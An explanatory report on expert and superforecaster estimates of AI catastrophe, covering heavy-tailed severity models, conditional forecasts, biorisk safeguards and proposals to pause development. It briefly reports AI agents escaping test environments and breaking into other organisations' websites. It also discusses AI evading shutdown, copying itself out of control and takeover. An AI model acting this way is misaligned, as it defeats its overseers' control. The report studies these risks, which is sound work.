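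The choice of experts may also have raised the estimates. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that each person rated only the risks they specialised in. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. They were AI risk specialists with no established forecasting record, and such specialists tend to give higher estimates than superforecasters, as they did in the XPT.

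The 24 probabilities can't simply be added up, because the same catastrophe could count under more than one heading. For example, an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If instead every catastrophe under the other headings also counted under dangerous capabilities, the chance would be only 21.5%. The researchers did not ask for the combined probability.

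The levels also don't match the classes in the first-match rule. The study's top level includes a disaster that kills two million people and then ends, which is concentrated harm. It also includes threats to humanity's existence and permanent authoritarian rule, which is a power seizure if a small group holds control. The "severe" level fits concentrated harm better, though it includes authoritarian takeovers that might never end.

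### How fast does probability fall as severity rises?

Dividing disasters into levels hides the fact that severity is continuous. Carpenter and colleagues borrow a standard insurance model that separates how often disasters happen from how bad each one is. The total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of disasters so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. If disasters happen on average λ times a year and each costs ξ on average, the expected loss is λξ a year. One disaster every ten years at an average cost of $20 billion gives an expected loss of $2 billion a year.

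The average can be very misleading when severity has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme cases are rare but not nearly as rare as the typical case would suggest. Suppose that disasters kill 100 people on average. If severity follows an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, only about one disaster in 22,000 kills 1,000 people or more. A common heavy-tailed alternative is a power law. For disasters that kill at least 50 people, it gives

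P(at least x deaths) = (x / 50)^(−α)

The exponent α determines how quickly disasters become rarer as the death toll rises. A disaster ten times as deadly as another is a tenth as likely if α is 1, and 63% as likely if α is 0.2.

Past disasters are a poor guide to how bad a heavy-tailed risk can get, because the worst event so far may be much smaller than the worst possible. Carpenter and colleagues use the writer Nassim Taleb's term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of treating past harms as the limit. They propose that one team write detailed accounts of disasters that have never happened, and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. Separating the two groups makes it easier for the underwriters to give a vivid but implausible story a very low probability. The US government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism, such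 as estimating their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta.

The method also shows how much an analyst misses by looking only at past events. Suppose an imagined disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion, for an expected loss of $500 million a year. An analyst with only a 30% chance of noticing it will on average miss 70% of that loss, or $350 million a year. Analysts can correct for this only if someone has imagined the disaster.

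### One distribution or two mechanisms?

LEAP's forecasts allow an illustrative estimate of α. A tenth of humanity is about 830 million people, roughly 17 million times LEAP's lower threshold of 50 deaths. But the experts' probabilities for 2050 fall only from 62% for the smaller event to 5% for the larger one if AI progress is rapid, or 1% if it is slow. These are drops by a factor of about 12 and 62.

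- **Rapid progress:** α = ln(62/5) / ln(17 million) ≈ 0.15
- **Slow progress:** α = ln(62/1) / ln(17 million) ≈ 0.25

On these numbers, a disaster ten times deadlier is only about 30–45% less likely. If α were 1, the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity would be less than one in ten million.

This calculation is unreliable, partly because the thresholds differ. Financial damage alone can meet the lower one, which must be met by a single event, while the higher one can be met by deaths spread over five years. The 62% is also not conditional on AI progress, whereas the 5% and 1% are each conditional on a particular pace. In addition, the 62% is the chance of at least one event, and allowing for several raises the exponents slightly, to about 0.18 and 0.27.

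A very small exponent more plausibly means that forecasters are thinking of two mechanisms than that they see one continuous range of disasters, in which a small accident could easily have been an enormous one. The harm from software errors, crashes and most cyberattacks is naturally limited, so their probability falls quickly as severity rises. An AI takeover or an engineered pandemic is less likely, but could kill billions once it starts. Carpenter and colleagues' model can represent this by adding together several kinds of disaster, each with its own frequency and severity.

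The two explanations give different predictions for disasters of intermediate size. The table uses the rapid-progress forecast, and its last column assumes that 57 of the 62 percentage points come from ordinary disasters with an exponent of 1, and the other 5 from a mechanism that always kills at least a tenth of humanity.

| Deaths by 2050 | One power law | Two mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 | 62% | 62% |
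| At least 1,000 | 39% | 8% |
| At least 1 million | 14% | 5% |
| At least 830 million | 5% | 5% |

Asking the LEAP panel for the probability of 1,000 deaths and of a million deaths would therefore show which picture is closer to its members' beliefs. Metaculus forecasts weakly suggest that, at the lower end, the probability falls slowly as the death toll rises. *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* stood at 75% in January 2025 for 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, compared with the later 40% for 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. However, the forecasts are nine months apart, and the financial threshold rises 200-fold while the number of deaths rises only tenfold.

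If a single power law with such a small exponent were correct, disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity would account for over 80% of expected deaths. The average death toll would be infinite if population size did not limit it. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the average loss is finite, so their method would need a similar limit to work with these exponents.

### Would a limited disaster serve as a warning?

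Some LEAP forecasters doubted that an AI disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because smaller disasters would first lead governments to require protective measures. Such measures might help, since the Delphi experts thought pragmatic mitigations would nearly halve the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities.

People can also respond to warnings that kill nobody. In August and September 2026, it emerged that AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had escaped from their test environments, and that some of OpenAI's had broken into other organisations' websites. Vedomosti reports that Amodei then called for slower development of the most advanced models, with support from Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The LEAP experts also think governments may act without waiting for a disaster. They gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European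 Union will restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030, but only about a 16% chance of a major harm event by 2031. Even if every such event led to a restriction, these forecasts would imply at least about a 34% chance of a restriction without a major harm event.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a model of a race to build AGI to argue that a disaster alone would change very little. Suppose the first company to release AGI wins a prize worth 10 and the other wins nothing. Whichever company releases it, there is a 5% chance of a disaster in which each loses 100. Releasing first is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and letting the rival go first is worth −5, so going first is better by 10. If a smaller disaster convinces both companies that they would each lose 300, the values become −5 and −15. Going first is still better by 10, because each company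 suffers the same loss whoever causes the disaster.

A warning that a disaster would be worse than expected could even speed up the race, if each company thinks its rival's system is more dangerous than its own. Suppose going first is worth 10 to a company, before counting the risk of disaster, and the company thinks its own system has a 5% chance of causing one and its rival's has a 10% chance. Its advantage from going first is 15 if a disaster would mean a loss of 100, and 25 if the loss would be 300. Liability would change this. If both systems have a 5% chance of causing a disaster and the company that causes one must pay an extra 300, going first is worse than waiting by 5.

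The model may understate the effect of warnings because it assumes that somebody will release AGI. If both companies have an equal chance of winning, racing is worth 0 to each when a disaster counts as a loss of 100, and −10 when it counts as a loss of 300. An enforceable agreement to stop would be worth 0 in either case. A warning that a disaster would be worse therefore gives both companies a reason to want rules that bind them equally, even though it gives neither a reason to slow down alone.

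*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can also take years to build, and would come too late if work began only once the dangerous capabilities existed. If AI progress is rapid by 2030, AI could well surpass the best humans before any disaster on the scale of LEAP's lower threshold happens. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) therefore recommends researching in advance emergency plans, how to shut down an AI that has copied itself out of its developer's control, and which past disasters led to useful change.

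A limited disaster could also make a larger one more likely. If special forces had boarded the Chinese ship, the immediate harm might have been small, but a war between two nuclear powers could have followed. Barak's "hot mess" follows a similar course after a limited terrorist attack. Such incidents are most dangerous when one country blames another. A limited disaster is most likely to be useful as a warning when everyone agrees that AI caused it and there is an obvious remedy, such as requiring a person to check intelligence before a military operation.

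A disaster could raise forecasts of later catastrophe even if it served as a useful warning, because it would be evidence that AI is more dangerous, or safeguards weaker, than people had thought. After an AI-assisted attack, a forecaster could raise their estimate of extinction while believing that laws passed in response had made extinction less likely than it would otherwise have been.

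## How do the probabilities change as AI becomes more capable?

Forecasts of catastrophe depend heavily on how capable the forecaster expects AI to become. To separate that expectation from the judgement of risk, researchers ask people to estimate the risk assuming that AI reaches a particular milestone. Forecasters still have to judge who would build such AI, what safeguards would exist and how governments would respond, and their estimates average over the different possibilities.

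Assuming that AI will reach a milestone can also change forecasts for the years before it. In the ninth round of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how much money victims would report losing to cybercrime. If AI progress by 2030 is rapid, the median expert expects losses of $31 billion in 2026, compared with $25 billion if it is slow. The forecasts differ because rapid progress by 2030 is more likely if AI is already improving quickly in 2026.

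### What different milestones require

Forecasters use the word "AGI" for quite different levels of ability, and some milestones depend on more than ability:

| Milestone | Used by | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | XPT follow-up survey | Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or AI changes the world just as profoundly |
| Transformative AI | XPT follow-up survey | World output in one year is more than 15% above its previous peak |
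| AGI | LEAP, eighth round | A commercial AI system beats a top-tenth professional at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour |
| Rapid progress | LEAP | By the end of 2030, AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks |
| AGI | Alexander | AI is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs |
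| Point of no return | Alexander | People have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wants to eliminate humanity |

AI that did all office work brilliantly but could not control a robot would count as AGI in LEAP. It would not fully replace human labour, because plumbers and nurses would still have work. LEAP's progress scenarios describe what AI can do, even if laws or habits stop people from using it. AI counts as transformative only if people use it, because unused AI can't raise world output.

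The forecast dates also depend on the definitions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median LEAP expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, so the implied overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). Alexander gives a 50% chance by 2034, but for a less demanding level of ability.

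The point of no return is a much stronger assumption than AGI. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 50% chance that it comes within ten years of AGI, and a 25% chance that it takes more than 50 years. Anyone who assumes it has accepted that AI could defeat everyone who tried to stop it, which many sceptics reject. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that AGI leads to a point of no return this century, but accepts Alexander's 20% chance that the first AI systems past that point will want to eliminate humanity. If those systems then succeed, the sceptic's chance of extinction given AGI is 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%. The superforecasters' median in the XPT follow-up survey is also 1%, so they could agree with Alexander about AI's motives even though his figure is 20%.

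### Slow and rapid progress in LEAP

In the same round of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period. These are the median expert's answers:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress by 2030 | Rapid progress by 2030 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

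The institute's headline finding is that rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold. That holds for the risk by 2050 and by 2100, but the risk by 2030 rises about twelvefold. The twelvefold figure is less reliable because it comes from dividing by a very small number, the slow-progress median of 0.08%. If that median had been 0.2%, the ratio for 2030 would also have been five. In absolute terms, rapid progress adds about 0.9 percentage points of risk by 2030 and 8 points by 2100.

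The later dates are more puzzling. Progress that is slow until 2030 could speed up afterwards. If a slow start only delayed the same AI by 15 years, the yearly risk between 2050 and 2100 should be similar in both worlds. Subtracting the medians gives 5 points of added risk over those 50 years after rapid progress, and only 1 point after slow progress. (Differences between medians are only a rough guide to what individuals believe.)

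The experts may think that AI is safer when it arrives gradually. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress raises the risk because governments and society have less time to adapt. The experts may instead take slow progress by 2030 as a sign that AI will remain limited for decades. Asking them to assume slow progress until 2030 and rapid progress in the 2030s would help separate these explanations.

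LEAP also has a moderate scenario, but the institute's report on the round gives catastrophe forecasts only for slow and rapid progress, so any estimate of the overall risk depends on an assumption about moderate progress. Suppose someone gives slow progress a 25% chance, moderate progress 50% and rapid progress 25%, and accepts the experts' forecasts for 2100. Slow progress then contributes 0.5 percentage points to the total, and rapid progress contributes 2.5. If the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, it contributes 1 to 5 points, so the total is between 4% and 8%.

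The choice of forecasters matters about as much as the scenario. In the XPT, AI experts gave 12% and superforecasters gave 2.13% for the same death toll by 2100, without assuming any milestone. That gap is slightly larger than the one between LEAP's rapid and slow scenarios.

### AI's share of all catastrophic risk

The institute also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause, including nuclear war and natural pandemics. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance of one by 2100 and attributes 67% of that risk to AI. AI's share is roughly 30% if progress is slow.

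These figures suggest that experts expect AI progress to make little difference to the risk of catastrophe from other causes. With rapid progress, subtracting AI's 10% from the total of 15% leaves 5%. With slow progress, AI's 2% is 30% of the total risk, which implies a total of about 6.7% and leaves 4.7% for other causes. Forecasters could have expected faster AI progress to lower this remaining risk, for example through better vaccines, or to raise it, for example through an arms race. However, the division between AI and other causes is uncertain. Some forecasters could hardly imagine a catastrophe without AI because they thought it was becoming so involved in every route to one, while others considered the main non-AI dangers substantial in their own right.

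Rapid progress has a smaller proportional effect on cybercrime. The median expert expects reported losses of $70 billion in 2031 if progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow, a difference of 52%. With rapid progress, losses have a one-in-four chance of reaching $93 billion or more. Cybercrime would do great damage at either pace, but a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity may require abilities that AI would have only if progress is rapid.

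### How close was AI to the rapid scenario in late 2026?

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) quotes the slow scenario in full. In that scenario, by the end of 2030, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can write a respectable short story but not a good novel, and it rarely solves difficult problems in new ways. Robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, but more slowly than most people. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

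By December 2026, AI had exceeded parts of the slow scenario. It had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI was further behind at physical work. In December 2025, Metaculus users did not expect household robots that could do various chores until mid-2032. Slow progress in robotics could therefore keep the world out of the rapid scenario even if AI surpassed the best mathematicians and programmers.

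AI has already improved faster than the LEAP experts expected. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but before it closed, the testing organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT forecasters had also underestimated AI progress.

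If such results lead someone to move 20 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress, their total chance of catastrophe by 2100 should rise by 1.6 points (0.20 × the 8-point difference between the two scenarios).

Bouchard objects that even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress. Without an option for stagnation, the list could lead people to expect more progress than they otherwise would. Connacher Murphy, one of LEAP's authors, replied that panellists choose the scenario that fits best, so "slow" also covers worlds with less progress than it describes. He added that some panellists thought AI had already reached the level of progress in the slow scenario in 2025.

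His reply means that "rapid" has no upper limit either, so it covers everything from AI that only just matches the best humans to superintelligence far beyond them. Suppose an expert thinks that one in seven rapid futures contains superintelligence by 2030, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% in those futures and 5% in the rest. Their average would be 10%, the same as the LEAP median, even though they don't put the risk at 10% in either case.

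### AGI by 2070 in the XPT

The XPT itself had no questions about extinction that assumed a milestone. The follow-up survey did, and Hadshar compares its medians with the tournament forecasts of the same people:

| Question | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21–23) |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100, no milestone assumed | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
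| Extinction by 2100, given transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2200, given transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The superforecasters' estimate more than quadruples when they assume AGI or transformative AI, but the increase may only reflect a change in the question. The follow-up question covered extinction from any cause, for which the XPT's superforecasters had already given a median of 1% by 2100 without assuming AGI. If they took the follow-up question literally, assuming AGI may not have changed their estimate. Their estimate did more than quadruple if they took the question to mean extinction caused by AI, but we can't tell from the medians which reading was more common.

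The groups differ more clearly in their estimates for 2200. If AGI arrives by 2070, superforecasters place two-thirds of the extinction risk before 2200 in the 22nd century, while experts place only a seventh of it there. A forecast that stops at 2100 therefore omits most of the risk that superforecasters see before 2200.

### Pandemic risk, with and without safeguards

The danger at any milestone also depends on safety efforts. Alexander estimates a 20% chance of AI systems that want to eliminate humanity, assuming companies' current efforts. The estimate would be 50% if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives encourage.

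In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute varied ability and safeguards separately in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a study of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters, for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The study covered thirteen possible AI abilities. The median expert's answers included:

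| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, but strong safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies keep their best models private and protect them against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions. The law also requires companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. On these numbers, the safeguards remove about 89% of the increase (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). The study's abstract gives the 1.5% and the 0.4%, which are based on different assumptions about AI, but leaves out the 1.25%, so readers could easily think that safeguards reduce the risk from 1.5% to 0.4%.

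The differences are larger over several years. If the yearly risk stayed constant for a decade, the total risk would be about 3% at 0.3% a year, about 4% at 0.4% and about 14% at 1.5%.

The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME article carried by Wish Pittsburgh, and most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached that milestone by April 2025. Someone who had forecast a 1.5% risk for 2028 if AI matched the virologists, and who had learned nothing else relevant, should then have put the risk at 1.5%.

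A later survey is a rough test of whether people did. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made at least four months after o3's result. Their median for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. They were different people from those in the earlier survey, with a different mix of expertise, and some may not have known about o3's result. The survey is still a reason to doubt that people will adopt their conditional forecast when the condition comes true.

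They may have been right not to adopt it, since solving problems on paper is different from working in a laboratory. In an eight-week trial, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three core laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. The median forecaster had expected 27% and 12%, respectively. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI can enable people with limited training to match or outperform experts on biology tasks done on a computer.

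After seeing the trial results, forecasters lowered their median for a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would put the risk at 0.7% if, in a repeat of the trial with newer models, 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. If half succeeded, they would put it at 1.3%. Success in the laboratory could therefore rise fivefold while the risk only roughly doubled, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to spread the virus. Forecasters expected the success rate with AI to reach only 11% by 2030.

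### Conditional trees

Researchers can also start from the catastrophe and look for the milestones that are most informative about its probability. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change this estimate. A conditional tree arranges such events by date, branches on whether each one happens, and gives a new probability of extinction at the end of each branch.

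The researchers turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute answering each question. The researchers then chose 13 questions for a longer survey of the same superforecasters and 11 experts worried about AI.

The questions were ranked by *value of information*, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their belief. A question about an alarming but almost impossible event scores low, as does one about a likely event that would not change the forecaster's belief.

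Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give an example. A worried forecaster puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. There is a 20% chance of some reassuring event, such as a breakthrough in alignment. If it happens, the forecaster's estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two is still 25%:

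0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

This has to be so, because a forecaster who expected to become less worried on average should already be less worried. The expected size of the change, in either direction, is

0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 ≈ 7.5 percentage points

The researchers' own measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. For a probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

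Entropy measures the forecaster's uncertainty in bits. It is one at a probability of 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. At a 25% probability of catastrophe, it is 0.811. Once the forecaster learns whether the event has happened, it will be 0.335 if it has and 0.878 if it hasn't, so the expected value is 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769. Learning the answer therefore removes 0.042 bits on average, about 5% of the forecaster's uncertainty.

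By this measure, the most discussed milestones provide little information. Learning the answer to a popular Metaculus question about AI matching human intelligence would remove only 0.14% of the eight superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. The figure is 6.34% for a question about AI causing large numbers of deaths by 2050, followed by an ineffectual response. Among questions that end by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites.

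Superforecasters and experts learned from different events. The table shows how many times higher each group's estimate of extinction would be if the event happened:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| By 2030, pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.9 | 0.8 |
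| By about 2030, AI passes a Turing test (convincing judges that it is human) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| By 2050, developers have to disable an AI that tries to gain power | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| By 2070, investment in AI is high and signs of safety are poor | 1.3 | 4.2 |

The superforecasters' average estimate started at 0.25% and the experts' at 16.8%. The first event in the table would raise the superforecasters' estimate to only about 3.4%, far below where the experts began. These multipliers are rough because only four to six experts answered each question, and one superforecaster or expert with a strong view could greatly change an average. The 0.8 multiplier for pathogens may therefore be noise.

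A small change in a question's wording can also reverse an event's effect on forecasts. Experts said they would become more worried about extinction if AI restricted people's rights, and the Forecasting Research Institute explained that such an event might not provoke a useful response. Another group of worried experts said their estimates would fall after a series of increasingly deadly disasters, mostly because people would take the danger more seriously. The superforecasters' estimate rose 23-fold for AI causing large-scale deaths, but that question also specified a poor response.

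### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues put similar questions to 11 sceptics of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about it. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Participants read background material, debated online and summarised each other's views in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

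The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The arguments themselves changed few minds. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing attention from governments and the public.

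Differing expectations about whether AI will become powerful explain almost none of the gap. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the concerned group gave 88%. For any disaster D and milestone M,

P(D|M) ≤ P(D) / P(M)

because futures that contain both cannot be more likely than all the futures that contain D. Applied to the medians, this gives at most 0.13% for the sceptics (0.12 / 0.90) and 23% for the concerned group (20 / 0.88). Assuming powerful AI by 2100 would therefore leave the two groups about as far apart as before.

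The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed more about timing. Asked when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median date of 2045, and the sceptics gave a median of 2450. The sceptics also expected society to change slowly and had little faith in theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, had often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

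Participants and researchers came up with about 250 *cruxes*, near-term questions whose answers might change people's minds. The best ones for the sceptics concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment. Both groups said they would learn from whether METR, or a similar organisation, finds by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, because it would demonstrate what they had doubted in theory. The concerned group would be reassured if there were no such finding, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities.

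The answer to that question would narrow the median pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, a reduction of only 5%, yet it was one of the best questions found. Questions about near-term economic effects, and most questions about AI ability, would narrow the gap less. Knowing what AI can do in 2030 may therefore change each group's estimate without bringing the two estimates much closer together.

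### Which categories have conditional forecasts?

Most of these forecasts cover only one or two kinds of bad outcome:

| Assumption | Extinction | Death of more than a tenth of humanity | Lasting loss | Concentrated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid instead of slow progress by 2030 (LEAP experts) | no separate figure | 2% → 10% by 2100, including extinction | only a proxy, authoritarian government | cybercrime losses 52% higher in 2031 |
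| AGI by 2070 (XPT superforecasters) | 0.225% → 1% by 2100 | none | none | none |
| AI passes the point of no return (Alexander) | 20% chance that it wants to eliminate humanity | none | part of a further 24% | none |
| AI matches top virologists on a test (biology experts) | none | none | none | 0.3% → 1.5% for an epidemic in 2028 |

The epidemic forecast could also include a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, but its threshold is only 100,000 deaths. LEAP's forecast of a major AI-driven harm event isn't conditional on a particular pace of AI progress, so it can't be used to estimate how much AI capability affects the probability of limited disasters.

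The largest gap in these surveys is that none gives a separate probability of a permanent power seizure at any milestone. LEAP's forecast about authoritarian governments provides little information about whether people could later regain control.

This gap could hide most of the effect of more capable AI. A forecaster might expect a more powerful AI to take over more easily and with less bloodshed, because resistance would be hopeless. Suppose this forecaster puts the chance of mass death at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and the chance of lasting loss at 5% if progress is slow and 30% if it is rapid. Rapid progress then raises the chance of one outcome or the other by 33 percentage points, but LEAP's question about deaths would capture only 8 of them.

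## How do the probabilities change if AI development is paused?

A pause is an enforced halt or strict slowing of work on more capable AI. Two forecasters who both assume a pause may be picturing very different worlds, because a government could stop any of several activities:

- **Training:** companies stop the huge computing runs that produce new models.
- **Post-training:** companies stop the further training that turns a finished model into a better assistant or agent.
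- **Research:** people stop looking for more efficient algorithms.
- **Deployment:** companies may build new models but not release them.

Stopping deployment keeps a dangerous new model away from terrorists, but it does little to prevent a takeover, because the company can still use the model internally to build a stronger one. Stopping large training runs still allows post-training and research, so AI keeps improving, though more slowly. Research is the hardest to stop, since much of it needs no equipment that inspectors could find.

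How a pause ends also matters. In an interview with Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Toby Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause, because a pause implies that development resumes automatically, while a moratorium lasts until society decides to end it. Either one requires countries to check on each other. Ord thinks people dismiss the possibility of such checks too quickly, and suggests chips that report their location, physical inspections, and matched cuts in computing power.

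### The chance of a release restriction

By early December 2026, the United States and China had not agreed to pause AI development. Leaders of the main AI companies had called for slower progress, but no binding agreement had followed.

LEAP has a forecast for a much weaker measure. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gives a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Superforecasters also give 50% by 2030. Those who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous abilities had arrived, and pointed to powers that the European Union's AI Act would bring into effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later one thought that voluntary restraint would replace government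 action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may release it.

On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count as a "yes" because Anthropic had already released both models. A government could therefore cut off most of the world from a released model without it counting, while a short delay to one new model might be enough. Neither action would require companies to stop training, so the 50% is not a forecast of a pause in any of the stronger senses.

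### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ties the probability of AI takeover to political will. The plans differ mainly in *lead time*, the time that developers can spend on safety before competition forces them on:

- **Plan A:** strong international cooperation gives the world about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled rise in AI ability. The risk of takeover is 7%.
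- **Plan B:** the US government secures one to three years.
- **Plan C:** the leading AI company has a lead of two to nine months and spends it on misalignment. It then quickly hands the work over to AI systems, perhaps in a "janky" way.
- **Plan D:** the company as a whole has little interest. A small team inside it, with limited computing power, tries to get useful safety research out of the AI and to prepare a handover that is plausibly safe.
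- **Plan E:** hardly anyone is working on the problem, so the priority is to create more political will. The risk of takeover is 75%.

The risk is more than ten times higher under Plan E than under Plan A. The ten-year delay accounts for only part of this 68-point difference, because a world that could agree on Plan A would probably also have more safety researchers, stricter regulators and more cautious companies. Greenblatt nevertheless concludes that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies rather than on a treaty.

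### AI 2040's slowdown

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, published a much more detailed plan, *AI 2040*. Its six authors include Thomas Larsen and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The two had earlier co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The new scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

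Its main proposal is also called Plan A. Kokotajlo explains its four principles in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

- **Buy time.** Governments prohibit an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, faster and faster.
- **Make research transparent.** Companies publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, though customers' conversations stay private.
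- **Spread AI widely.** Several companies in several countries reach about the same level, so nobody gains an overwhelming lead.
- **Make progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the computing power that the other has built since it began.

In the scenario, the two countries make the deal in 2029 and stop all new training for about six months. Existing data centres keep serving customers while inspectors install monitoring equipment. Training then resumes at a pace both sides accept. In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, the countries stop training again and use vast numbers of these systems to work on alignment. This second halt can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

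The plan is slow only compared with the alternative. Under it, the world economy nearly doubles every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Someone who takes "pause" to mean that the world stays as it is in 2026 for ten years is therefore forecasting a different scenario.

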